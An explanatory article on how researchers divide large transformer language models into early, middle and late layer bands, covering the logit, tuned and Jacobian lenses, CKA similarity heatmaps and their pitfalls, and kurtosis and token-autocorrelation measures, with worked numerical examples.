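# Bands of layers in large transformers and the metrics used to find them

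## What does it mean to divide a language model into bands of layers?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Almost all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a long stack of processing steps called layers. The layers share the same structure but behave differently at different depths, and neighboring layers tend to behave alike. Researchers therefore often divide the stack into early, middle and late bands of consecutive layers and attribute different work to each. Where they place the boundaries depends on how they examine the layers. The usual tool is a lens, a function that converts a layer's internal numbers into scores for words.

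### From tokens to a prediction

Before a transformer processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much early work on model internals, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which in the largest GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers. The model then keeps one vector of this length, called the residual stream, at each token position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it.

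If h_l stands for the residual stream at layer l, the step to the next layer is

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

where F_l(h_l) is the update that layer l computes. Because layers add to the vector and never replace it, what an early layer writes can survive to the end unless a later layer cancels it. The update comes from two components. Attention moves information between positions: at each position it weighs the current and earlier positions and brings over part of their content. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and performs a nonlinear computation on whatever the vector holds there.

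After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at each token and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row gives one score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The probabilities computed from the vector at token i are the model's prediction for token i+1.

At the first layer, the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Between that layer and the output, the model has to do whatever work the prediction requires. One prompt in the study is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer depends on the animal being a spider, but the word "spider" appears in neither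 the prompt nor the answer. If the model works out "spider" before "eight", there should be a depth at which the residual stream encodes the first but not the second. Training determines what each layer does, without engineers assigning steps to particular layers, so researchers have to discover any division of labor by measurement.

Models also differ in how many layers they have, which makes layer numbers hard to compare across models. Researchers often use relative depth instead, which is a layer's position as a percentage of the total. A relative depth of 50% is layer 24 in the 48-layer GPT-2 and layer 40 in an 80-layer model.

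### The logit lens

The simplest way to read an intermediate layer is to pretend that it is the last one. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the residual stream of GPT-2 at each layer and applied the model's own output step to it:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before the unembedding. The result is a readout, a set of scores over the vocabulary for one layer at one token position.

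The readouts changed with depth in a recognizable order. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses that the remaining layers refined. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top continuation was "oreceptor" at one stage and only later the correct "oregressive". Not every case showed all of these phases, but by the middle layers the eventual answer usually ranked near the top.

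This might not have worked, since each layer could in principle store its results in its own code. nostalgebraist pointed to two things that tend to keep the layers in a shared set of coordinates. Addition in the residual stream makes it easy for a layer to leave the vector mostly unchanged, and weight decay, a training penalty, favors many small changes over a few large ones. Early readouts almost never resembled the input token, although the same reasoning suggested that they would, and that readouts would turn gradually toward the output. However, an addendum to the post noted that the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of some 50,000.

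This early picture already has phases, but they all belong to a single activity, the gradual improvement of a guess about the next token. nostalgebraist speculated that GPT "mostly 'thinks in predictive space'". The stronger claim in the three-band picture is that the middle layers carry content that is neither the input nor a draft of the output. The logit lens is poorly suited to deciding between the two pictures, because its assumption that layers share coordinates fails in many models.

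In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions in most layers of GPT-Neo, an open model family. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token, which rarely happened in GPT-2. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average logit-lens distribution differed from the average final distribution by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by 0.0068 bits.

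The final residual vector equals h_l plus the updates from all later layers, and the logit lens sets those updates to zero. If their average is far from zero, the unembedding matrix receives a vector unlike any it normally receives. The statistics of the residual stream also drift with depth, so the same feature may point in different directions at different layers. When the lens output at an early layer is unreadable, the layer may therefore lack readable content, or it may hold content in different coordinates from those the lens uses.

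### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected for the mismatch by training. Their tuned lens gives each layer a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l, which together translate that layer's coordinates into those of the last layer:

tuned lens(h_l) = logit lens(A_l h_l + b_l)

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only A_l and b_l to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final output distribution. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth and had much less systematic bias. In causal tests, the directions that most influenced the tuned lens also tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output.

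A translator is trained to match the model's final answer, so it will use any early clue to guess that answer, whether or not the model has computed it yet. This is a problem for studying the middle of the network. Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on a prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after an unstated intermediate step, "Mars". With the tuned lens, "red" appeared from a relative depth of 38% onward and largely displaced "Mars". They also found that in roughly the first third of the model, the matrix A_l did almost nothing. Nearly all of the difference from the logit lens came from the constant b_l, which is the same for every text.

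### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues based the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, on cause and effect instead of prediction. A small change to the residual stream at layer l and position t passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at the same position and, through attention, at later positions t'. The shift is approximately the original change multiplied by a matrix called the Jacobian, ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t. The entry in row i and column j is how much coordinate i of the final vector moves per unit of movement in coordinate j at layer l.

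The lens uses the average of many such matrices:

J_l = E [ ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t ]

E stands for the average over source positions t, over the same and all later positions t' in the text, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble the model's pretraining data. This leaves one square matrix per layer, with as many rows and columns as the residual stream has coordinates. The readout is then

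J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

From the inside outward, h_l is the residual stream at layer l for some text, and J_l maps it to the end of the network using its average effect there. Norm is the model's final rescaling, W_U produces a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Replacing J_l with the identity matrix, which leaves h_l unchanged, gives the logit lens. The version for Sonnet 4.5 maps to the penultimate layer instead of the last, because the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts.

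Unlike an ordinary gradient, the method averages over many prompts. On the spider prompt, strengthening the model's representation of a spider makes "8" more likely. On a prompt about what lives in the garden shed, it might make "spider" more likely, and on one about phobias, "fear". A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the use of a concept in that context with the model's general tendency to put the concept into words. Averaging over a thousand prompts largely cancels the particular uses, because they differ, and leaves the tendency to say "spider", now or some words later. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of invited responses, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method". However, it makes the map less precise, because the same linear map is applied in every context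 and is only approximate in each. The map also has one entry per token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" can appear only in pieces.

On the Mars prompt, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments below a relative depth of 58%. Gurnee and colleagues then ran six sets of prompts with known hidden steps. The J-lens recovered the steps more often than the other lenses on every set, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Even a J-lens averaged over only ten prompts beat the other lenses. However, it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. The tests measure exactly what the J-lens was designed to expose, so they do not show that it is better for every purpose, but they do make it the natural choice for testing whether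 the middle layers hold something other than the coming output. The logit lens picks up much of the same content where it works at all, which makes it less likely that the J-lens's results are artifacts of the method.

### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

With the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues divide Claude Sonnet 4.5 as follows.

| Band | Their name | Relative depth | Typical J-lens readout |
|---|---|---|---|
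| Early | Sensory | 0 to about 38% | Noisy, mostly uninterpretable |
| Middle | Workspace | About 38% to about 92% | Abstract concepts that persist across tokens |
| Late | Motor | About 92% to 100% | The token the model is about to output |

The percentages are less precise than they look. The measurements come from 25 evenly spaced layers, renumbered from 0 to 100, so neighboring samples are about four points apart. The middle band could begin anywhere between the samples at 33 and 38, which is why the paper also places its start at "about a third" of the depth. If the layer at 92 belongs to the middle band, as it does in the paper's experiments, the late band contains only two sampled layers, at 96 and 100. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that they placed this later boundary by inspecting the statistics, without a principled definition of what separates a "workspace" representation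 from a "motor" one.

The choice of boundaries can affect results, because researchers then read and intervene only inside the band. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) fixed a "workspace band" for each of five open-weight models before testing a new lens, and counted a hidden concept as found if it ranked among the top ten at any layer in the band. A wider band would have given the same lens more chances to succeed.

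The word "workspace" comes from neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that the brain consists of many specialized processes that run without awareness, and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that all of them can read from. Gurnee and colleagues see a functional resemblance because the model can report the content of its middle layers, reason with it and use it for many different purposes. They do not claim that a transformer has the brain's architecture. It has no clearly separate input modules, and information passes through its layers once, without the recurrent loops that sustain activity in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, find many parallels but also list many differences. In the same collection, Butlin and colleagues remain unsure about parts of the case for a global workspace. The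 measurements are calculations on vectors and don't depend on the analogy, so a reader who rejects it can still use them and call the bands "early", "middle" and "late".

### Activations and lens vectors

Those calculations can start from two different kinds of object, and a boundary in one need not be a boundary in the other.

An activation is the residual stream that a particular text produces at a particular layer and position. A lens vector is the direction that a lens assigns to a vocabulary token, such as "spider", at a given layer. For the J-lens, the lens vectors at layer l are the rows of the matrix W_U J_l, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Unlike activations, lens vectors don't change with the text once the lens has been computed.

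A readout ranks tokens by the inner product of each token's lens vector (adjusted for the model's final normalization) with the activation, as Gong and colleagues explain. The more strongly the activation points along the "spider" direction, the higher "spider" ranks. The same method works on vectors other than activations. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to find which words rank highest for an arbitrary direction in the residual stream.

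Gurnee and colleagues use five measures to divide the layers into bands. They compute two from the lens vectors alone. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two layers arrange the vocabulary, and effective linear dimensionality is the share of available directions over which the lens vectors spread. The other three measures describe readouts, so they require text. Next-token accuracy is the share of positions where the readout's top tokens include the model's own next-token prediction. Excess kurtosis is high when a few tokens score far above the rest, and token autocorrelation is high when the same token ranks first at nearby positions.

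The activation at layer l reflects what the layers up to l have written to the residual stream. J_l summarizes the layers after l, so the lens vectors reflect what those layers will, on average, do with a given direction. A sudden change in the lens vectors at 38% depth is therefore evidence about how later layers use the residual stream from that depth on, but it does not show that the content of the stream changes there.

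Lens vectors also cover only a small part of that content. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations in the middle band with combinations of at most a few dozen lens vectors, which never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions did. An early layer could therefore have rich activations even if its lens vectors cluster around a few directions.

The choice of lens matters just as much. The logit lens's vectors are the rows of W_U at every layer, so comparing layers by these vectors would show no bands in any model. Any bands in the geometry of the J-lens vectors come entirely from J_l.

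## How does CKA compare layers, and what does a block in the heatmap mean?

The most direct evidence for bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a heatmap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens vectors of every pair of sampled layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1. With the layers along both axes, the scores form three square blocks on the diagonal: an early block covering about a third of the depth, a long middle block and a small late block. Layers in the same block are more similar to one another than to layers in other blocks.

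A block in the heatmap shows mainly that its layers represent the items similarly along the few directions in which the items vary most, because CKA's formula gives those directions most of the weight. The layers may still perform different computations.

### The formula

CKA compares two layers through the similarities between items, such as a thousand sentences or all the tokens in a vocabulary. It computes how similar every item is to every other item within each layer, then checks whether the same pairs are similar in both layers. Comparing layers coordinate by coordinate isn't reliable, because the seventh coordinate of one layer may have nothing to do with the seventh coordinate of another. In some networks it isn't even possible, because the layers have different numbers of coordinates.

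Let X be a matrix with one row per item and one column per coordinate of the first layer, and let Y hold the same items at the second layer. Centering subtracts the mean from each column, so that every column sums to zero. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ||X^T Y||_F^2 / (||X^T X||_F ||Y^T Y||_F)

X^T is the transpose of X, and ||·||_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared inner products between every coordinate of X and every coordinate of Y. This equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XX^T and YY^T, the two tables of inner products between items. The denominator ensures that a layer compared with itself scores 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables, each treated as one long vector.

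*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare neural network layers. The linear version is equivalent to the RV coefficient, which dates from 1976. In the paper's tests, CKA correctly matched the layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, which earlier measures failed to do.

Rotating a layer's representation or multiplying all of it by the same number does not change its linear CKA score, because neither operation affects the relative distances between items. Other linear transformations, such as stretching a single coordinate, do change the score. Kornblith and colleagues chose this behavior deliberately. They proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation cannot tell representations apart when a layer has at least as many independent coordinates as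 items. They also argued that the relative size of directions is informative, because separately trained networks develop similar large directions.

Suppose a layer's output X is multiplied by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix A, replacing X with XA and W with A^(-1)W leaves the product unchanged, so the network computes the same function. But the CKA between X and XA can be well below 1.

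### A worked example

Four items in two dimensions are enough to show how the formula behaves.

| Item | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (-1, 0) | (-1, 1) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, -1) |
| D | (0, -1) | (0, -1) |

All columns sum to zero, so no centering is necessary. The first coordinate is the same in both layers. The second coordinate is 0, 0, 1, -1 in X and 1, 1, -1, -1 in Y. The inner product of these two columns is 0, so they are uncorrelated.

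The only nonzero entry of X^T Y is the 2 from the shared first coordinate, so the numerator is 2² = 4. X^T X has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, which gives a norm of √8, and Y^T Y has 2 and 4, which gives √20. CKA is therefore 4 / (√8 × √20), or 0.32. The low score seems reasonable, since the layers share only one of their two coordinates.

Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 in both layers turns the 2s that come from it into 200s. The numerator becomes 40,000, the denominator becomes √40,004 × √40,016, or about 40,010, and CKA rises to 0.9998. The second coordinates are still unrelated, and items C and D still sit at the same point in Y and on opposite sides of the origin in X, even though a score this close to 1 would suggest two almost identical layers.

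A version of the formula based on principal components explains the jump. Principal components are the directions along which a set of items varies most, in descending order of variance. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, write the numerator as a sum over all pairs of components, one from each layer. Each pair contributes its squared overlap multiplied by the variances of both components. Stretching a shared direction by a factor of 10 in both layers multiplies its variance by 100 in each, and its contribution by 10,000. If the first component holds nearly all the variance in both layers, CKA measures little more than how closely those two components align.

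A single unusual item can have the same effect. If we add a fifth item at (20, 0) in both layers to the original four, CKA after centering rises from 0.32 to 0.9999, even though the original four items have not changed relative to one another.

The score can also mislead by falling when the information in two layers is the same. Suppose a copy of X has its first coordinate multiplied by 10. The copy contains exactly the same information, and a later layer could undo the stretching by adjusting its weights, but CKA still falls from 1 to 0.71. A boundary in a heatmap may therefore mark a change in the relative strength of directions, with no change in what the layers encode.

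### Blocks caused by a few inputs

Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. In 2021 they had reported that very deep or very wide image classifiers contain long runs of layers with almost identical representations according to CKA. These blocks appeared when a network was large relative to its training set. However, the first principal component shared by a block's layers differed greatly between networks with the same design but different random starting weights. If the blocks reflected a general division of labor, we would expect more agreement between training runs.

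Their 2022 paper traced the blocks to a small group of images. Most test images had small projections onto the first principal component, but a few had projections orders of magnitude above the median. These few images shared a blue background in one network and a white background in another network of the same design. They produced unusually large activations throughout the block, and plain images filled with the shared background color produced even larger ones.

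The researchers then left out the 10% of test images with the largest projections and recomputed the heatmap. They examined three training runs of a 164-layer network, and the block disappeared in all three. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. Randomly changing image colors during training also weakened the blocks, which supports the explanation.

The blocks reflected a real, strong signal about background color that the networks carried through many layers. But the signal came from a minority of inputs, and a high CKA score gave almost no information about how the layers represented everything else. The same could happen in a language model, where a strong direction in the residual stream persists from layer to layer by default.

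The remedy is to repeat the analysis without the items that contribute most. If the block remains, the layers also resemble each other on the other items. Switching to another kernel, the function that scores how similar two items are, is not enough. Nguyen and colleagues found particularly strong blocks with the linear kernel, but the other kernels they tried were also sensitive to the dominant images.

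### Bias from small samples

CKA is also too high when there are few items relative to the number of coordinates. Every item has a positive inner product with itself, so the diagonals of both similarity tables are positive even if the layers are unrelated. With few items, these diagonals make up much of the overlap.

If two layers contain random, unrelated data, with n items and p equally variable coordinates in each layer, ordinary linear CKA between them is close to p / (n + p), although the correct value is 0. This gives 0.43 for 1,000 items and 768 coordinates, and 0.99 for 32 items and 4,096 coordinates. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually less extreme, but it can still make all layers look alike.

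Debiased CKA corrects this bias by replacing each term in the formula with an unbiased estimate, which leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the remaining sums. One check is to randomly shuffle the items of one layer before comparing it with the other, which should bring the score to about 0. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports scores of at most 0.00054 on this check with 25,000 samples.

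The number of samples needed also depends on the kernel. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), which compares models on images, linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images. CKA with a kernel that emphasizes close neighbors still varied slightly more than linear CKA, even with 30,000 images.

Recording only some of a layer's coordinates can instead bias CKA downward. A formula in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) implies that two perfectly aligned representations with an effective dimension of 100 would score only about 0.50 if researchers sampled 100 coordinates from each. This bias matters less for language models because researchers can usually record the whole residual stream.

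Debiasing does not solve the problem of dominant directions. Nguyen and colleagues used an unbiased estimator throughout and still found the blocks caused by a few images.

### CKA on the activations of language models

Most CKA studies of language models use activations, so the items are texts or token positions.

A heatmap does not by itself say where one block ends and the next begins. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, turned this into a calculation. Let M be the table of CKA scores, so that row l lists how similar layer l is to every layer in the model. Their boundary score between layers l and l+1 is the distance between neighboring rows:

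δ_l = ||M_(l+1) - M_l||

The score is near zero when two neighboring layers resemble the rest of the model in the same way. A large peak marks a sharp boundary, while a gradual transition spreads the change over several layers and produces no single peak. Researchers have to decide how high a peak must be to count as a boundary.

Goel and colleagues found quite different patterns in the two models they examined. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had several boundaries, with two large compartments in the middle. The layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were all similar, except for the first and last. Neither pattern obviously matches the three blocks in Sonnet 4.5, although the comparison is loose because those blocks come from lens vectors.

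The similarity scores in these heatmaps may be inflated. The researchers averaged activations until each layer had only 32 rows, against thousands of coordinates, and their CKA formula does not correct for bias, so even unrelated representations could score high. Because both models went through the same procedure, the contrast between them is more trustworthy than the near-uniformity of Llama alone.

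Goel and colleagues also found some practical evidence for the contrast when choosing layers for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them. The small model receives activations from a few layers of the large one. On Qwen, choosing three layers by an entropy measure instead of a fixed rule increased the average number of accepted tokens by 1.6–2.2%. On Llama, the same method did about 1% worse than the fixed rule. The researchers attribute this to Llama's layers being more interchangeable, as its heatmap suggests. However, a variant that also used CKA boundaries to choose the three layers did slightly worse on average than the entropy method alone in every setting on both models.

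Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, used CKA to look for layers where the representation changes quickly. For each layer, they averaged its CKA with a few layers on either side, using the activation at the last token of each text. A low average marks such a layer. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the main change came between layers 8 and 14 on every dataset they tried, and little changed after layer 15. Layers 8 to 14 are roughly 25% to 44% of the way through the model, a range that includes the start of the middle band in Sonnet 4.5. This overlap is weak evidence for a common boundary, because the curves differed from model to model.

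Liu and colleagues then tested whether the change points matter. They fine-tuned each model, restored small groups of neighboring layers to their earlier weights, and measured how much the loss increased. A large increase meant that fine-tuning had made important changes in those layers. Across five instruction-tuned models and five datasets, restoring the old weights tended to increase the loss most in layers with lower CKA to their neighbors, with rank correlations from -0.51 to -0.97. In the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, which has the same architecture, the correlations were between -0.31 and 0.15. The architecture alone therefore doesn't explain the link, which may depend on the instruction tuning that the other models had already received.

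A change in only a few directions can produce a boundary. Liu and colleagues also compared the spaces spanned by the top principal components of neighboring layers. In one example, on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the first component hardly changed with depth. The similarity of the top-three spaces dropped at the same layers as CKA, but the similarity of the top-ten spaces showed no such pattern. Most of the measured shift thus came from the second and third components, in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. The boundary therefore does not mean that the representation as a whole was reorganized, although the fine-tuning results suggest that these directions may well be important.

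A high CKA score, even from a debiased estimator, does not show that two layers support the same computation. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it. They matched layers by relative depth and computed debiased CKA on 1,000 short stories. Similarity fell from 0.9998 in the earliest pair to 0.79 in the last, averaging 0.92. When they matched layers by number instead, layer 5 scored only 0.31. This is unsurprising because layer 5 is the last layer in DistilGPT-2 but near the middle of GPT-2.

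But on prompts that mention two people and then say that one gave something to the other, GPT-2 preferred the correct name in 94.8% of cases and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2%, which is worse than chance. The smaller model lacked the late attention heads that GPT-2 uses for this task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured CKA on stories, not on these prompts, so the result does not prove that the activations were similar during the task. It does show that a smaller model can lose a specific ability even when its activations on ordinary text are broadly similar to the larger model's.

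### What changes when the items are lens vectors

In the heatmap of Sonnet 4.5, the items are vocabulary tokens, each represented by its J-lens vector. If "spider" and "web" have similar vectors at one layer but not at another, that lowers the CKA score between the two layers.

Bias from small samples is a minor concern when the whole vocabulary is used. For the vocabulary size and vector length of the largest GPT-2, the formula for random data gives a CKA of only about 0.03. There could still be dominant items, but they would now be tokens with unusually long lens vectors. We can apply the test of Nguyen and colleagues directly by leaving out the tokens with the largest projections on the first component and checking whether the blocks remain.

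The formula also simplifies, because the lens vectors at layer l are the rows of W_U J_l. Let S be the covariance matrix of the rows of W_U, the unembedding matrix. Substituting the lens vectors into linear CKA gives

CKA(l, k) = ||J_l^T S J_k||_F^2 / (||J_l^T S J_l||_F ||J_k^T S J_k||_F)

The vocabulary now enters only through S, which is the same for every layer. (Including the scaling factors of the model's final normalization in the lens vectors, as Gong and colleagues do, changes S equally for all layers.) The heatmap therefore compares the average Jacobians, with extra weight on directions in which the unembedding vectors differ most.

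The equation makes it possible to work out what happens if J_l has low rank, meaning that it passes on only a few directions. In the extreme case it has a single one:

J_l = s_l a_l b_l^T

The vector b_l is the direction at layer l that has an effect, a_l is the direction in which the effect arrives at the end of the network, and s_l is its strength. All the lens vectors at this layer then lie along b_l and differ only in length and sign. If layers l and k both have this form, the expression for CKA reduces to

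CKA(l, k) = (a_l^T S a_k)^2 / ((a_l^T S a_l)(a_k^T S a_k))

This is a squared correlation that measures whether a_l and a_k favor the same tokens. The strengths cancel, as do b_l and b_k, so two layers could have a CKA of 1 even if their lens vectors pointed in perpendicular directions of the residual stream.

Such agreement is quite likely among early layers. A change at layer 5 has to pass through layer 10, so for a single prompt and position, changes at either layer go through the same processing after layer 10. If that processing pushes most changes toward one output direction, changes at both layers will tend to move the output that way. The averaging in the J-lens and the movement of information between positions make the relationship less exact, but the tendency should remain.

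This could explain the early block in Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues found that the early lens vectors occupy only a small part of the available dimensions, so a few shared directions can dominate CKA. The early layers may form a block because the lens gives them all the same simple arrangement of tokens, rather than because they perform a common function. The middle block is harder to explain this way because its lens vectors spread over many more dimensions.

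Low rank can also create the boundary between the two blocks. If the lens vectors at one layer vary along a single direction and those at another vary equally along m directions, CKA between the layers cannot exceed 1/√m. For m = 100, the limit is 0.1, even if the single direction is one of the 100. Because a jump in dimensionality is enough to make CKA fall, the CKA boundary and the rise in dimensionality at about the same depth should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

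Gurnee and colleagues infer the functions of the bands by combining the heatmap with an argument about the first and last layers. Lens vectors at the last layer must relate to the next token. At the first layer, the residual stream can encode only the current token, so the lens vectors there cannot mean much. If the first and last layers belong to separate blocks, the middle block is the place to look for abstract content. This is a reasonable way to choose where to look, but it does not establish what the middle layers contain.

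### How sharp and how stable are the blocks?

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the published heatmap makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. They add that the transition is more gradual in some models and that blocks sometimes contain smaller blocks.

The exaggeration comes from computing CKA at only some layers. In a 100-layer model, for example, similarity to the first layer might fall steadily from 0.9 at layer 34 to 0.3 at layer 38. A heatmap of all the layers would show a gradual decline. A heatmap of every fourth layer, starting at layer 2, would include layers 34 and 38 but none between them, so the same decline would look abrupt. Boundary scores have the same weakness, because the distance between two sampled rows includes all the change in the skipped layers.

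The lens itself could also introduce error, because J_l is an average over a limited set of prompts, and a different or larger set might give different blocks. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and text. Their version of the J-lens gives equal weight to image, text and formatting tokens, and counts only effects on text positions. They fitted it on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts and drew the CKA heatmap for each fit.

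A broad difference between early and late layers was visible with a single prompt. With more prompts, the region of high similarity among the early layers became clearer, and at 100 the pattern was already close to the one at 1,000. Random variation between prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the broad pattern in this model. However, all the prompts came from one collection of questions about images, so the test does not show what would happen with a different kind of text. More prompts also cannot correct an error built into the method, such as summarizing a layer's varied effects with one average matrix.

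Huang and Wang also drew the heatmap for eight other vision-language models. In the Qwen and DeepSeek families, the early layers of the language component were similar to one another, and the later layers were more distinct. In the three Gemma models, similarity stayed high through much of the network. The lens vectors of these models also occupied few dimensions over most of that range, as expected if a few shared directions produced the high scores.

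Huang and Wang checked how often the model's final answer was among the top eight tokens of the readout. In Gemma, as in other models, the rate was low in the early layers and then rose sharply. The lens's readout of the activations changed a great deal across layers, even though the arrangement of the lens vectors changed little. The Gemma heatmaps, which compare only that arrangement, could therefore wrongly suggest that these models have no bands.

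## What do kurtosis and token autocorrelation reveal about a layer?

CKA on lens vectors compares layers without using any text, so it can miss changes in the lens's readouts of actual activations, as with the Gemma models. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also use measures computed from those readouts, including excess kurtosis and token autocorrelation.

Abstract content that persists across tokens should produce high kurtosis and high token autocorrelation. However, neither measure depends on what the tokens mean, and how the lens is built can affect both.

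### Excess kurtosis

At one layer and position, the lens gives every token w in the vocabulary a logit, z_w. If m is the average of these logits, then

excess kurtosis = mean[(z_w - m)^4] / (mean[(z_w - m)^2])^2 - 3

Both means run over the whole vocabulary. The fraction equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution, so subtracting 3 makes the value zero for a Gaussian readout. The fourth power gives extreme logits far more weight than ordinary ones.

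Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 tokens whose logits follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squares of the logits then add up to about 10,000 and the fourth powers to about 30,000. Raising one logit from 0 to 10 adds 100 to the first sum and 10,000 to the second. The mean square becomes 1.01 and the mean fourth power becomes 4, so the excess kurtosis is 4 / 1.01² - 3, or about 1. Raising ten logits from 0 to 10 gives means of 1.1 and 13, and an excess kurtosis of about 8.

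Kurtosis can fall as more tokens stand out. Raising 100 logits gives about 22, but raising 1,000 gives only about 4, because the raised logits then account for much of the spread. Kurtosis also depends on vocabulary size. In GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single logit ten standard deviations above the rest gives about 0.2 instead of 1. When models have vocabularies of different sizes, it is therefore safer to compare the shapes of their kurtosis curves than the heights.

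Kurtosis raises each deviation to the fourth power, which removes its sign. Lowering ten logits by ten standard deviations therefore also gives a kurtosis of about 8, even though no token then stands out at the top. Kurtosis also doesn't depend on which token stands out, so it is the same whether a readout puts "spider" or a meaningless word fragment far above everything else.

Gurnee and colleagues met this limit when they used kurtosis to sort features. These features are directions in the residual stream found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break activations down into a small number of recurring parts. The researchers applied the lens to each feature's direction and computed the kurtosis of the resulting scores. A feature for numeric limits and ranges had a kurtosis of 20.9, at the 99.9th percentile, and its top tokens were forms of the word "limit" in several languages.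 A feature for the variable in a loop that counts down had a kurtosis of 0.3, and its top tokens had nothing to do with loops.

Kurtosis helped the researchers find features that can be put into words using the lens, but it could not distinguish abstract concepts from imminent outputs, because features that prompt the model to output one particular token immediately also had high kurtosis. To separate the two, the researchers had to look at the text. They classed a feature as an output feature if the actual next token was among its top ten lens tokens in more than 10% of its strongest activations.

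### Token autocorrelation

Autocorrelation adds the missing comparison between positions. For a given layer and a distance of d tokens, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take the token w_t that ranks first in the readout at position t.
2. Find the log probability of w_t in the readout at position t + d.
3. Find the log probability of w_t at randomly shuffled positions.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 2, and average over t.

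As a formula,

A(d) = mean[log p_(t+d)(w_t)] - mean[log p_s(w_t)]

where p_s is the readout at a shuffled position s. A positive value means that the top token at one position is more probable d tokens later than at an arbitrary position.

Gurnee and colleagues give two descriptions of what they measured. The text describes the rate at which the same concept stays at the top of the readout, while the plot's caption describes a difference in log probability. Their companion code does not appear to settle the question, since its README, reproduced in CodeKK's *jacobian-lens*, covers fitting, applying and viewing the lens but mentions no autocorrelation function. The caption is probably the better guide because it describes the plotted quantity directly, and Gong and colleagues also used log probabilities when they measured persistence in open models. The difference can matter because a token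 that slips from first to second place no longer counts toward the rate, while its log probability may hardly change.

A short passage shows how the calculation works: "Keepers feed hungry seals. Judges read long verdicts." For simplicity, suppose each of the eight words is one token and the punctuation is ignored. Suppose also that a middle layer's readout ranks "zoo" first throughout the first sentence and "court" first throughout the second. Each has a probability of 0.4 in its own sentence and 0.001 in the other.

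The top token stays the same from one word to the next in six cases out of seven, and the average natural log probability of the old top token at the next word is -1.77. A randomly chosen other word is in the same sentence, and so has the same top token, in only three cases out of seven, and the average there is -4.34. The autocorrelation is the difference, 2.57, so the top token is typically about 13 times as probable at the next word as at a random one.

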